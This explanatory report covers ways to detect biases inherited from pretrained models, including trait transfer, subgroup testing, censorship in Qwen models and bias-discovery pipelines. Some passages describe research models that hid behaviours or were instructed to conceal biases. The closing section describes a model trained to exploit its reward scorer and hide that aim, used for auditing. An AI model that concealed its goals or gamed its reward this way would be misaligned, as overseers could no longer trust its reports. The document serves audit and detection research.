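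The trait also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the conversation. One student, a Qwen model, learned a preference for wolves under Qwen's default system prompt. It named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% before training. A fragile trait is less likely to cause trouble, but testers can easily miss one that appears only under a particular prompt.

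The effect may not always be so fragile. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, and Nief and colleagues could not examine those cases. For now, the risk seems greatest for a firm that uses one copy of a model to write training data for another copy and fine-tunes with LoRA. Reading or filtering the data will not protect the firm, because the numbers look ordinary.

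Liu and colleagues propose a defence that measures, during training, how far the student has moved in the direction of the trait and penalises movement beyond a set range. This reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But they derive the direction by comparing a prompt that states the trait with neutral prompts, so the method can only guard against a trait that somebody has already named.

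## Why ordinary testing misses biases in a downloaded model

Most fixes for an inherited bias work only after somebody has noticed it, and firms rely mainly on testing to find it. What a firm can test depends on how much of the model it can see.

### What each level of access allows

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open models, describes model release as a gradient, from models kept inside the developer's organisation to models anyone can download. Three levels of access matter most to someone looking for bias.

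| Access | Checks the user can run | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only (the supplier runs the model and the user sends it inputs) | Count errors by subgroup; change one detail of an input and compare the outputs | The model's internal features; whether the model or a separate filter produced an answer; changes the supplier makes after the test |
| Open weights | The same checks on a copy that stays fixed; examine or remove features; compare the model with others; fine-tune it | The training data, except by inference |
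| Fully open | All of these; search the training data; retrain with part of the data left out | Little in principle, but retraining a large model costs more than most firms can afford |

A firm that tests a model online and then ships the downloaded version has tested a different product, and the results may not apply to the one it ships. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, cites earlier research in which DeepSeek and Qwen models behaved differently when run through the companies' online services than when run as local copies.

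Open weights let outsiders run checks that are impossible through an ordinary interface. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such check on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the post-trained model's internal values on harmless prompts, then looked for groups of prompts on which the two models still differed. The models differed most on prompts about political topics sensitive in China. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2, the models differed less on these prompts than on the average harmless prompt, so the result reflects something about Qwen and not the method. The paper concludes that somebody installed the behaviour deliberately, but a difference in internal values can't show that.

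In that check, the researchers supplied the groups of prompts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models' internal features without choosing a topic beforehand and found a feature in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government.

Because OLMo's developers published its training data as well as its weights, Yahia and colleagues could relate the model's stereotypes to word pairs in its pretraining text. With the weights alone, they could have measured the stereotypes but not looked for their source.

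Many firms also use models that someone other than the original developer has modified. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and other people have built more than 300,000 derivatives from them (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). A firm that downloads a derivative depends on what Alibaba and the derivative's maker each chose to disclose.

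### What developers check

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on pretrained models and surveyed 86. In the survey, 96% rated checking the content of pretraining data as very or extremely important. But only three interviewees described examining the content of any dataset, and they typically looked at a sample or read the supplier's description. Eight interviewees relied on the company behind the model to follow safe practices. Fourteen tested the model's safety themselves, in some cases by trying a few randomly selected questions.

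The survey and the interviews involved different people, so the contrast may exaggerate the gap between belief and practice. The survey also left out any practice that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned, so it didn't measure how often people examine pretraining data. One reason developers don't examine this data may be that they can't. Of eleven obstacles, respondents agreed most with poor documentation and a shortage of staff, which tied with an average score of 4.26 out of 5.

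Gao and colleagues also classified 874 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. They attributed 440 to unreliable models and only four to the content of pretraining data. The low count is poor evidence that pretraining data rarely cause harm. Someone reporting that a car misidentified an object, for example, is unlikely to know what the car's network learned before the manufacturer obtained it.

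### How a subgroup disappears in the total

Even a careful tester can miss a severe bias if it affects few people. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in a test, and the detector misses 20% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The total miss rate is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0119,

or 1.19%, instead of the 1% it would be without the bias. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, that means about 12 misses instead of 10. Chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by about three, so nobody would find 12 remarkable. The firm would need about 11,000 pedestrians before the extra 0.19 points exceeded twice the usual random variation. It would also have to know that the rate should have been exactly 1%.

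The firm can learn far more from the same images if it labels the wheelchair users. About ten of the 1,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector misses two of them on average. If its true miss rate for wheelchair users were 1%, it would miss two or more out of ten only 0.4% of the time, so that result would be suspicious. The firm has a fair chance (62%) of seeing at least two misses in the test set it already owns, if it thinks to check wheelchair users.

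A clean result on a small group is much less reassuring than it appears. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among 100 people is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

A detector that misses 2.95% of wheelchair users has a 5% chance of finding all 100 in a test, so a detector that finds all 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 wheelchair users. If about 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a firm that collects street images at random would need about 30,000 pedestrians to find that many.

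Biases can also depend on combinations of attributes. Li and colleagues, for example, found that detectors missed women more often than men mainly at night. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as darkness, rain or carrying an umbrella, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. To test each combination on 300 cases, the firm would need 307,200 labelled pedestrians even if every combination were equally common. In practice, most combinations are rare. If each attribute applies independently to one pedestrian in ten, any particular three occur together in only one in a thousand.

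Searching all the combinations also produces false alarms. Suppose the firm tests ten cases of each combination and investigates any with two or more misses. Even if the detector is unbiased and misses 1% of people in every combination, about four of the 1,024 will have two or more misses by chance. The firm can check these on new images, but it has to budget for the extra tests.

### Test sets that share the training set's flaws

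Developers usually make a test set by collecting images, shuffling them and setting some aside. This keeps the test images out of training, but it also gives them the same accidental correlations as the training images. In the earlier example, where the pictures of pedestrians come from a supplier that compresses its files heavily, adding a million test images from the same sources would make the measured accuracy more precise but no closer to the accuracy on the road.

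In Dack and Dai's X-ray collections, too, the source of a randomly selected test image is as easy to identify as that of a training image. The test set for the PubMedCLIP-based classifier included some harder images, but too few for the classifier's poor results on them to show in the overall figure.

The two-weight classifier used earlier to explain fine-tuning also shows why equally accurate models can behave differently in use. The first feature, x₁, is 1 if a picture shows a person and −1 if it doesn't. The second, x₂, is 1 for heavy compression and −1 for light compression. In the firm's data the two features always have the same value, so the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ depends on the weights only through their sum.

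Suppose the firm is choosing between two pretrained models. Model A has weights (2, 0) and relies on the person, while model B has weights (0, 2) and relies on compression. Both give the same score to every picture the firm owns, so they make the same errors and receive the same adjustments during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises each weight by 0.5, model A ends with (2.5, 0.5) and model B with (0.5, 2.5).

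| Picture | Features | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, heavy compression | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Empty street, light compression | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| Pedestrian in a customer's car, light compression | (1, −1) | 2 | −2 |

In the customer's car, model A gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.88 and model B gives 0.12. No test on the firm's own data, however large, could have revealed the difference. Researchers call such a problem underspecified because several models can reach the required accuracy on the same data. In this example, the pretrained weights determine which one the firm gets. In a large network, the random seed can matter too, as it did for the stereotype scores of Yahia and colleagues' language models.

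A single lightly compressed picture of a pedestrian would distinguish the two models. If the firm suspected compression, it could take such a picture deliberately. Even without that suspicion, it could find the fault by testing on images from cars in ordinary use, where the accidental correlation no longer holds. An independently collected test set is therefore more useful than a much larger one from the old sources, although it can't expose a correlation that both sources share.

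### A dispute over chest X-rays

Even when testers know which bias to look for, they can't always tell whether a network has it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 X-rays. The average AUC was a respectable 0.81 to 0.86. They then measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often the networks marked an X-ray "no finding" when the record showed a disease.

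In MIMIC-CXR, the largest collection, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher still for some combinations of these groups. For example, the networks underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women.

The networks mislabeled healthy patients as diseased less often in these groups. If they were merely less accurate for these groups, they should have made more of these errors too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were selectively labeling patients in under-served groups as healthy.

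Bernhardt and colleagues objected that the test could not support this conclusion, partly because of the labels. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease, but their doctors overlooked it in 20 of them, so those 20 X-rays are labelled "no finding". A network that copies the doctors gets a perfect score despite missing 20 sick people, while one that recognises the disease in all 100 is marked wrong on 20. Random splitting puts these false labels in the test set as well as the training set, so the test can make an unfair network look fair or a fair one look unfair.

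The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain the results. The accurate network in this example would appear to report too much disease in the under-served group, whereas the networks that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested reported too little. If doctors did overlook disease in these groups, the real gap could be larger than the measured one.

A better explanation may be that the groups differ in how common disease is. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that in CheXpert, another of the collections, 9% of Black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. A network that can infer a patient's age from the image will take this into account:

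odds of "no finding" = (strength of the evidence in the image) × (odds in the group).

The odds of "no finding" are 0.09/0.91 = 0.10 in the older group and 0.21/0.79 = 0.27 in the younger, about 2.7 times as high. If an image gives an older woman a 15% probability of "no finding", the same evidence gives a younger woman about 32%. With a threshold of 25% for everyone, the network marks only the younger woman "no finding". Over many patients, it will miss more disease in younger women and raise fewer false alarms about them, the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed.

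The result is just as harmful for a sick young woman, and Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the networks are fair. They argue that the cause matters because developers can correct for differences in prevalence, for instance by adjusting thresholds, but not for false labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are sceptical of separate thresholds because estimates for small groups are imprecise and the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

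The most underdiagnosed groups also differ between collections. In the NIH collection, they were men and patients over 80, but the rate for the over-80s was estimated from only 37 test images. With that few images, an error rate of about 30% has a margin of roughly 15 points either way. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier fairness study of the same three collections, notes that MIMIC-CXR comes from an emergency department and that CheXpert contains more patients referred for specialist care. It calls the labels "silver" at best, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. When researchers compared CheXpert's "no finding" labels with radiologists' own annotations, the F1 score was only 0.76.

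Later evidence makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a pretrained model on MIMIC and found that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so sampling error can't explain the gap. But old and young patients differ greatly in how often they are ill, and the study used the same dataset as before, so both of Bernhardt and colleagues' objections still apply. Settling the matter would take test images labeled from confirmed outcomes and a comparison that accounts for differences in prevalence, and a hospital that downloads a model and a public test set has neither.

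### One try against sixteen

Several 2026 studies show how a good score can hide a weakness even when the labels are right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, order or layout change but the difficulty stays the same.

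Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c_j times on question j, the probability that four randomly chosen tries on each of the four questions would all be right is

family score = Π_j [ C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4) ],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right every time scores 1. With a single mistake on one question, that question contributes C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the score for the whole family falls to a third.

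| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop occurs because even a small error rate adds up over 16 tries. The five best models averaged about 96.9% on a single try. If their errors were random, they would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 85.8%, because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, which this report counts as bias rather than random error.

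The models also shared weaknesses. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but made only 11 mistakes in 324 tries on the other three. A tester who used one of those three would have seen an error rate of about 3% instead of 72%.

Testers' intuition about difficulty would not have helped much. Across 19 kinds of question, people tended to do worse where the models did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people but not for the models.

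Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so their figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Refusals also count as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

### The same choice, held less firmly

A common test for unfairness gives a model two versions of a case that differ only in a person's race or gender, and checks whether the decision changes. *FairStress*, released in October 2026 by Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, tests what happens after the decision. In each of its 300 scenarios, a model chooses between two people, such as two candidates for an engineering job. The prompt then includes an argument for one of them, for example that a senior leader has recommended that person, and a matched prompt makes the same argument for the other. Variations in identity and argument turn these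 scenarios into more than 13 million test cases.

When the prompts contained no demographic information, the models behaved almost identically across matched versions. As the candidates' identities became more explicit, the same argument became more or less likely to change a model's decision depending on which group the argument favoured. A model can therefore pass the usual swap test and still drop a well-qualified candidate from one group more readily than one from another. This matters for a product in which users argue with the model.

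Some of these differences may not be biases. Some of the prompts appeal to historical disadvantage, which applies to only some groups, so a model might reasonably respond differently depending on the group. Ai2 acknowledges that its benchmark uses one definition of fairness, based on equal treatment. The argument about the senior leader avoids this problem because it should be equally strong whatever group a person belongs to.

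Indirect tests can also find stereotypes that direct questions miss. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a word association test by Bai and colleagues, who had found consistent stereotypes in models with little bias on direct questions. The model has to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. The score is

(share of the first type of word assigned to the stereotyped group) + (share of the second type assigned to the other group) − 1.

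If a model assigns 80% of career words to men and 70% of family words to women, it scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, where 0 means no overall preference. The study found that letting a model reason before it answers lowers the score on some of these tests. The same weights can therefore look more or less biased depending on whether reasoning is turned on, so a firm needs to test with the setting its product will use. Word associations also don't establish that a model would make unfair decisions.

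### Accents and polite answers

Models that take speech as input can respond to a speaker's accent as well as to the words. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used another language model to judge the answers given to speakers with different accents. In 88% of paired comparisons, the judge rated the answers equally respectful. A firm that checked only for rudeness would have found almost no difference between accents.

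The answers did differ in helpfulness. For one model, LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for speakers with a southern British accent than for those with an eastern European one. Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall, had a smaller gap of 0.14 points. When the judge instead had to pick the best and worst answers from a group, the differences between accents were too small to distinguish from chance.

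The choice of task affects the result too. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers varied with the speaker's accent on five tasks. On a second set of recordings, the average variation was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A firm that tested only candidate reviews would underestimate the bias in advice. The models ranked similarly on both sets of recordings (correlation 0.76), so the effect doesn't depend on one set, although the second had only 24 speakers.

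### Topics that Qwen avoids

Restrictions on political topics in Chinese models are well known, but they can stay hidden from a firm that chooses a model by its scores in mathematics or programming. Some safety tests even reward them. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help to spread propaganda and false claims, and its headline score counts a refusal as safe whether the model has recognised a harmful request or is avoiding the topic. Most Western models complied more often than the Chinese ones. To find out why, the study added 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China, and it concluded that part of the Chinese models' apparent caution was political censorship.

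*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the answers to be censored, compared with four for Interpretic's own modified version of the model. The company does not name the judging model or say whether anyone checked its decisions. It describes its modification only as a "targeted weight edit", so firms that use the modified version would be replacing one undocumented influence with another.

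A study in *PNAS Nexus* found that Chinese models refused to answer its questions more often than other models did. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, so an English-only test would understate the restrictions. Counting refusals also misses slanted answers. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. Only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced. The rest repeated official positions, changed the subject or refused.

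Further training does not necessarily remove the restrictions. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. Fortune (2026) describes an Oversight Board report in which American models also sometimes applied the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries to users elsewhere.

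The company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder on an ordinary programming task. It asked the model to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then ran standard attacks on the finished programs. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. When the prompt also asked for secure code, at least one attack still succeeded against 74% of the programs for the US contractor and 59% of those for the neutral client.

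These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not be typical. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of eleven tasks. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of Qwen3-Coder, and nobody independent had repeated the measurements by the start of November 2026. The experiment can't show whether anyone introduced the difference on purpose. A firm that tested the model's code in the usual way, with one neutral prompt, would have measured a high rate of security flaws but had no reason to suspect that the client's name affected it.

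## Methods for finding biases nobody has named

Hirundo's researchers decided to vary a client's name, and so discovered that it affects the security of the programs Qwen3-Coder writes. A firm that doesn't already suspect a particular bias needs a method that suggests possible biases to test. Several such methods exist, differing mainly in what they require. For some, it is enough to be able to send a model inputs and read its answers. Others need labelled test data on which the model has made mistakes, access to the model's internal features, or the training data.

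### Letting a language model propose the suspects

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete method that does not examine a model's internals. It is an automated pipeline for testing language models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The pipeline looks for properties of the input that systematically shift the decision but that the model does not cite as factors in the reasoning it writes before answering.

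The pipeline starts with ordinary inputs, such as 2,500 loan applications. A program groups them into ten clusters by similarity of meaning and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes properties that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It bases its proposals only on the applications, without access to any answers from the model under test.

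For each property, the proposing model also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. The pipeline uses these to produce two versions of each application that should otherwise be identical. Another language model reviews the pairs and rejects properties whose versions differ in other ways. This step removed 42% of the candidates. The model under test then decides on both versions in each remaining pair.

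To compare the decisions, the pipeline uses McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the decision changed. Suppose a firm writes 1,000 loan applications in a formal and a casual version and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 520 | 55 |
| Formal version rejected | 25 | 400 |

The decision changed for 80 applications. If tone had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and both counts would be close to 40. With b = 55 and c = 25, the test statistic is

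(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 80 = 11.25.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.08% of the time (p = 0.0008). The model approved 57.5% of the formal versions and 54.5% of the casual ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. Comparing these two percentages as if they came from separate groups of applicants would give p = 0.18, which is not statistically significant. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between applicants, which are far larger than the effect of tone.

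Testing many properties produces false alarms. If a firm tests 100 harmless properties at the usual 5% threshold, it can expect about five to look significant, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of properties tested:

corrected threshold = 0.05 / number of properties.

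The invented result passes the threshold for 50 properties, which is 0.001, but fails the threshold for 100, which is 0.0005. Each extra property tested makes every real bias a little harder to confirm. Confirming small effects also takes a lot of data. If tone changed the decision in 8% of pairs, as in the example, an effect of one percentage point would need about 8,700 applications to reach the threshold for 50 properties.

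To save money, the pipeline starts with 20 applications per cluster and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a property when the evidence is already overwhelming or the property has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. This saved about a third of the queries. The pipeline also drops any property that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

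### Effects of a few percentage points

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks: choosing candidates to interview (1,336 inputs), approving loans (2,500) and admitting students to university (1,500). The table gives some of the results for hiring and loans.

| What the model favoured | Task | Models | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female candidates | Hiring | Five of seven | 2.8 to 5.1 |
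| Signs that a candidate is Black | Hiring | Five of seven | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Ability in Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Proficiency in English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

The pipeline found the gender and race effects in the hiring data without anyone specifying them in advance. Earlier researchers had found the same effects by testing for them directly, so this is good evidence that the pipeline works. The effects of language ability and formal writing were new, although they did not appear consistently across the three tasks. The job description in the hiring task mentioned no language requirement.

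A small average effect can come from many changed decisions. The religion result has a p-value of about 0.0000009 over 2,500 applications, which implies that Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, mostly in favour of the minority religion. Some of those decisions might have changed anyway, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as an acceptable risk in the other, without mentioning religion in either.

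Only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which seems odd given that they passed such a strict test. The most likely reason is that the intervals ignore the pairing. In the invented example, ignoring the pairing would give an interval of 3 ± 4.3 points, which includes zero even though the paired evidence is strong.

The researchers also checked how often the pipeline misses a bias. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain properties and not to mention it, and the pipeline detected 34 of the 40 biases. It missed the other six because the program that checks the model's stated reasons wrongly classified the property as mentioned. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English four times.

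A bias that the proposing model does not suggest goes untested, however large it is, unless a person adds it. The pipeline offers no way to tell how many biases are missing. The model that reviewed the edited versions came within one point of human judges' ratings only 80% of the time, so some pairs probably still differ in more than the intended property.

The filter for stated reasons suits someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, but it is less suited to a firm that wants to know about every bias. Grok 4.1 Fast often comments on applicants' backgrounds, so the pipeline filtered out 87% of the properties in its admissions test and reported no biases there. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying biases still exist, so a firm concerned with safety should also examine the properties the filter removed.

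The same comparison could work for images. A firm could make pairs of street photographs, one with a zebra crossing and one without, and count how often the pedestrian detector's answer changes in each direction. Salman and colleagues made a simple edit of this kind when they pasted in tennis-ball shapes. Changing one feature of a real scene without altering anything else is harder, and the firm would still need a source of ideas about what to change.

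### Grouping a model's mistakes

Slice discovery gets its ideas from the mistakes a model has already made. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs on which the model does worse than average by at least a chosen margin ε,

average error in the slice > average error overall + ε,

and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The method needs labelled data that the model did not train on, because a deep network often makes almost no mistakes on its training data.

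Domino, a widely cited method from 2022, uses CLIP's features, which represent images and text in the same form. It groups images that look alike and that the model being tested misclassified in similar ways, then finds the text that best fits each group. For a pedestrian detector, a comparable method might return "people in front of shop windows", and the firm could then test whether the detector does worse on such images.

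The description comes from CLIP, however, and the cause of the errors lies in the model under test. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such explanations may be wrong or may reflect CLIP's own biases. They work with a type of network called a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named properties, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a photograph of a mole, and then computes the diagnosis from those properties alone. The researchers can change one predicted property and see how much the diagnosis changes. For a property that the network considers present with probability c, they calculate

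importance = (1 − c) × (change when set to absent) + c × (change when set to present).

One method uses a network that predicts a list of properties for each image and classifies the image from them. The method selects the properties that matter most for the misclassified images and groups together images with similar predictions for those properties. The network's own calculation provides an explanation for each group. On standard benchmarks, the method recovered known biases better than earlier methods. But an ordinary downloaded backbone does not work this way, so a firm would have to build its product around a network that does. A person or another program also has to supply the list of properties, which limits the method's usefulness against a bias nobody has thought of.

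It is unclear how often the discovered groups are real. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents another slice discovery method, reports that the field has no standard way to evaluate its results and no list of true slices to compare them with. Most benchmarks measure whether a method rediscovers a known bias, such as the backgrounds in the waterbird photographs. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some slices reflect noise. They rank slices by how consistent the wrong answers are and how similar the images are, and give less weight to very small groups.

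A group can also be misleading because the method selected its members for the model's errors on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recounts a finding by Johnson and colleagues that models that did badly on a discovered slice often did not do badly on the full group suggested by the slice's description. For example, suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians whatever they carry, and it misses five of the 100 people with umbrellas in a test set. A slice discovery program might group those five with five similar people whom the detector found. The slice would have a miss rate of 50%, and "people with umbrellas" would describe it accurately, even though umbrellas have no effect on the detector. The firm can catch this mistake by finding every image that fits the description, preferably in new data, and measuring the miss rate again.

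Slices that pass this check may still share a fault, so a list of 30 slices may reflect fewer than 30 biases. *HiBug2* defines slices by combinations of tags, such as an object's colour and pose, and reports that fixing one slice also improved the results on others that shared a tag with it.

Detectors pose a further problem because one picture can contain many people, and an error for the whole picture does not show which person caused it. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang (2025) points out that existing benchmarks mostly test classifying whole images, and introduces one for individual objects. Pedestrian detection is therefore one of the less tested uses of slice discovery.

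### Reading the features with a sparse autoencoder

Slice discovery cannot find a bias that causes no errors in the test data. About 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only about 15% were taken underwater. If the test photographs also show turtles on beaches, a network that relies on sand will make few errors for slice discovery to group. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) therefore searches the training images for properties that accompany each class unusually often.

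Their tool is a sparse autoencoder. A single number among a network's features often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the features hard to interpret. The autoencoder translates them into a much longer list in which most entries are zero, so that each entry can correspond to one recognisable thing. If z is the network's description of one patch of an image, the longer list is

f(z) = ReLU(W₁ z),

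where W₁ is a matrix of adjustable weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix, W₂, turns the list back into an approximation of z. Training minimises

‖z − W₂ f(z)‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f(z)).

The first term makes the list keep the information in z. The second penalizes every active entry, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The list is typically 16 or 32 times as long as z.

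Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on CLIP's features for ImageNet. For each entry, a language model wrote a short description, such as "sandy beach", based on the images that most activated that entry. These descriptions are only for human readers. The ranking of possible biases doesn't use them, so a property can appear in it even if nobody thought of that property beforehand.

The next step separates the properties that define a class from those that merely accompany it. Let P be CLIP's similarity score between a picture and the name of the class. Choi and Lim cover the part of each picture that shows property c, then show only that part, and calculate

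alignment = ½ [ P(whole picture) / P(without c) + P(only c) / P(whole picture) ],

with each ratio averaged over the pictures in the class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a turtle picture scores 0.30, but 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. The shell's alignment is ½ (1.50 + 0.90) = 1.20. If the picture scores 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 with only the beach, the beach's alignment is ½ (1.03 + 0.60) = 0.82. Properties with an alignment well above the average for the class count as part of what defines it, and the others count as context.

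Choi and Lim rank the context properties by how strongly each one is active, on average, across all the pictures in the class. They label a property a bias if its average is more than one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context properties. For example, if the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the limit is 0.05, so a beach at 0.11 is labeled a bias and an underwater background at 0.03 is not. ConceptScope found the known background bias in the waterbird photographs, as well as objects in ImageNet that often appear together and that nobody had annotated.

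The ranking compares a property only with other properties of the same class, so daylight could exceed the limit for every class even though it would not help a network tell the classes apart. The masking step assumes that a property occupies only part of the picture, but a compression mark may cover all of it. ConceptScope examines a dataset, so it shows what a network could have learned, and finding out whether a particular network learned it takes a further test. A firm can use ConceptScope on its own street images but not on pretraining images that the supplier has kept private. BiLRP, which revealed the reliance on printed text in X-rays, needs only the model and some example images.

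### Taking the object away

A much simpler test can detect cues that no concept list contains. The tester removes the thing the network is supposed to recognise and checks whether accuracy stays above chance. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained a network only on a seemingly blank 20 × 20 pixel patch of background from each image in a dataset. For Yale Faces B, a set of face photographs, the network identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by chance. For Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, its accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

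The patches from Yale Faces B showed no faces, so the pictures must have been taken or processed differently from person to person. The researchers did not need to know what the difference was to detect it.

This test could expose the compression problem in the earlier example, where a supplier provides most of the night images that contain pedestrians. The firm would cut a patch of plain road or sky from each night image and train a small network to predict whether the full image contained a person. If half the images contained a person, a network that found no useful signal in the patches would score about 50%. A score of 80% would show that the data contain a shortcut, although the firm would still have to determine whether it came from the compression, the camera or the weather.

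Some images have no blank area; every part of a tissue slide, for instance, may carry medical information. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose filtering the whole image with mathematical transforms that affect the visible content and the background traces differently. The patch test also trains a new network, so it reveals a flaw in the data but not whether the downloaded model relies on it. To check that, the firm could paint over the pedestrians in its test images and count how often its detector still reports a pedestrian. If the detector did so more often on zebra crossings than on plain road, the crossings would be influencing its answers.

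### Auditors who have to find a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well a search method works by planting a flaw in a model and giving it to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim. People can do such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as auditors.

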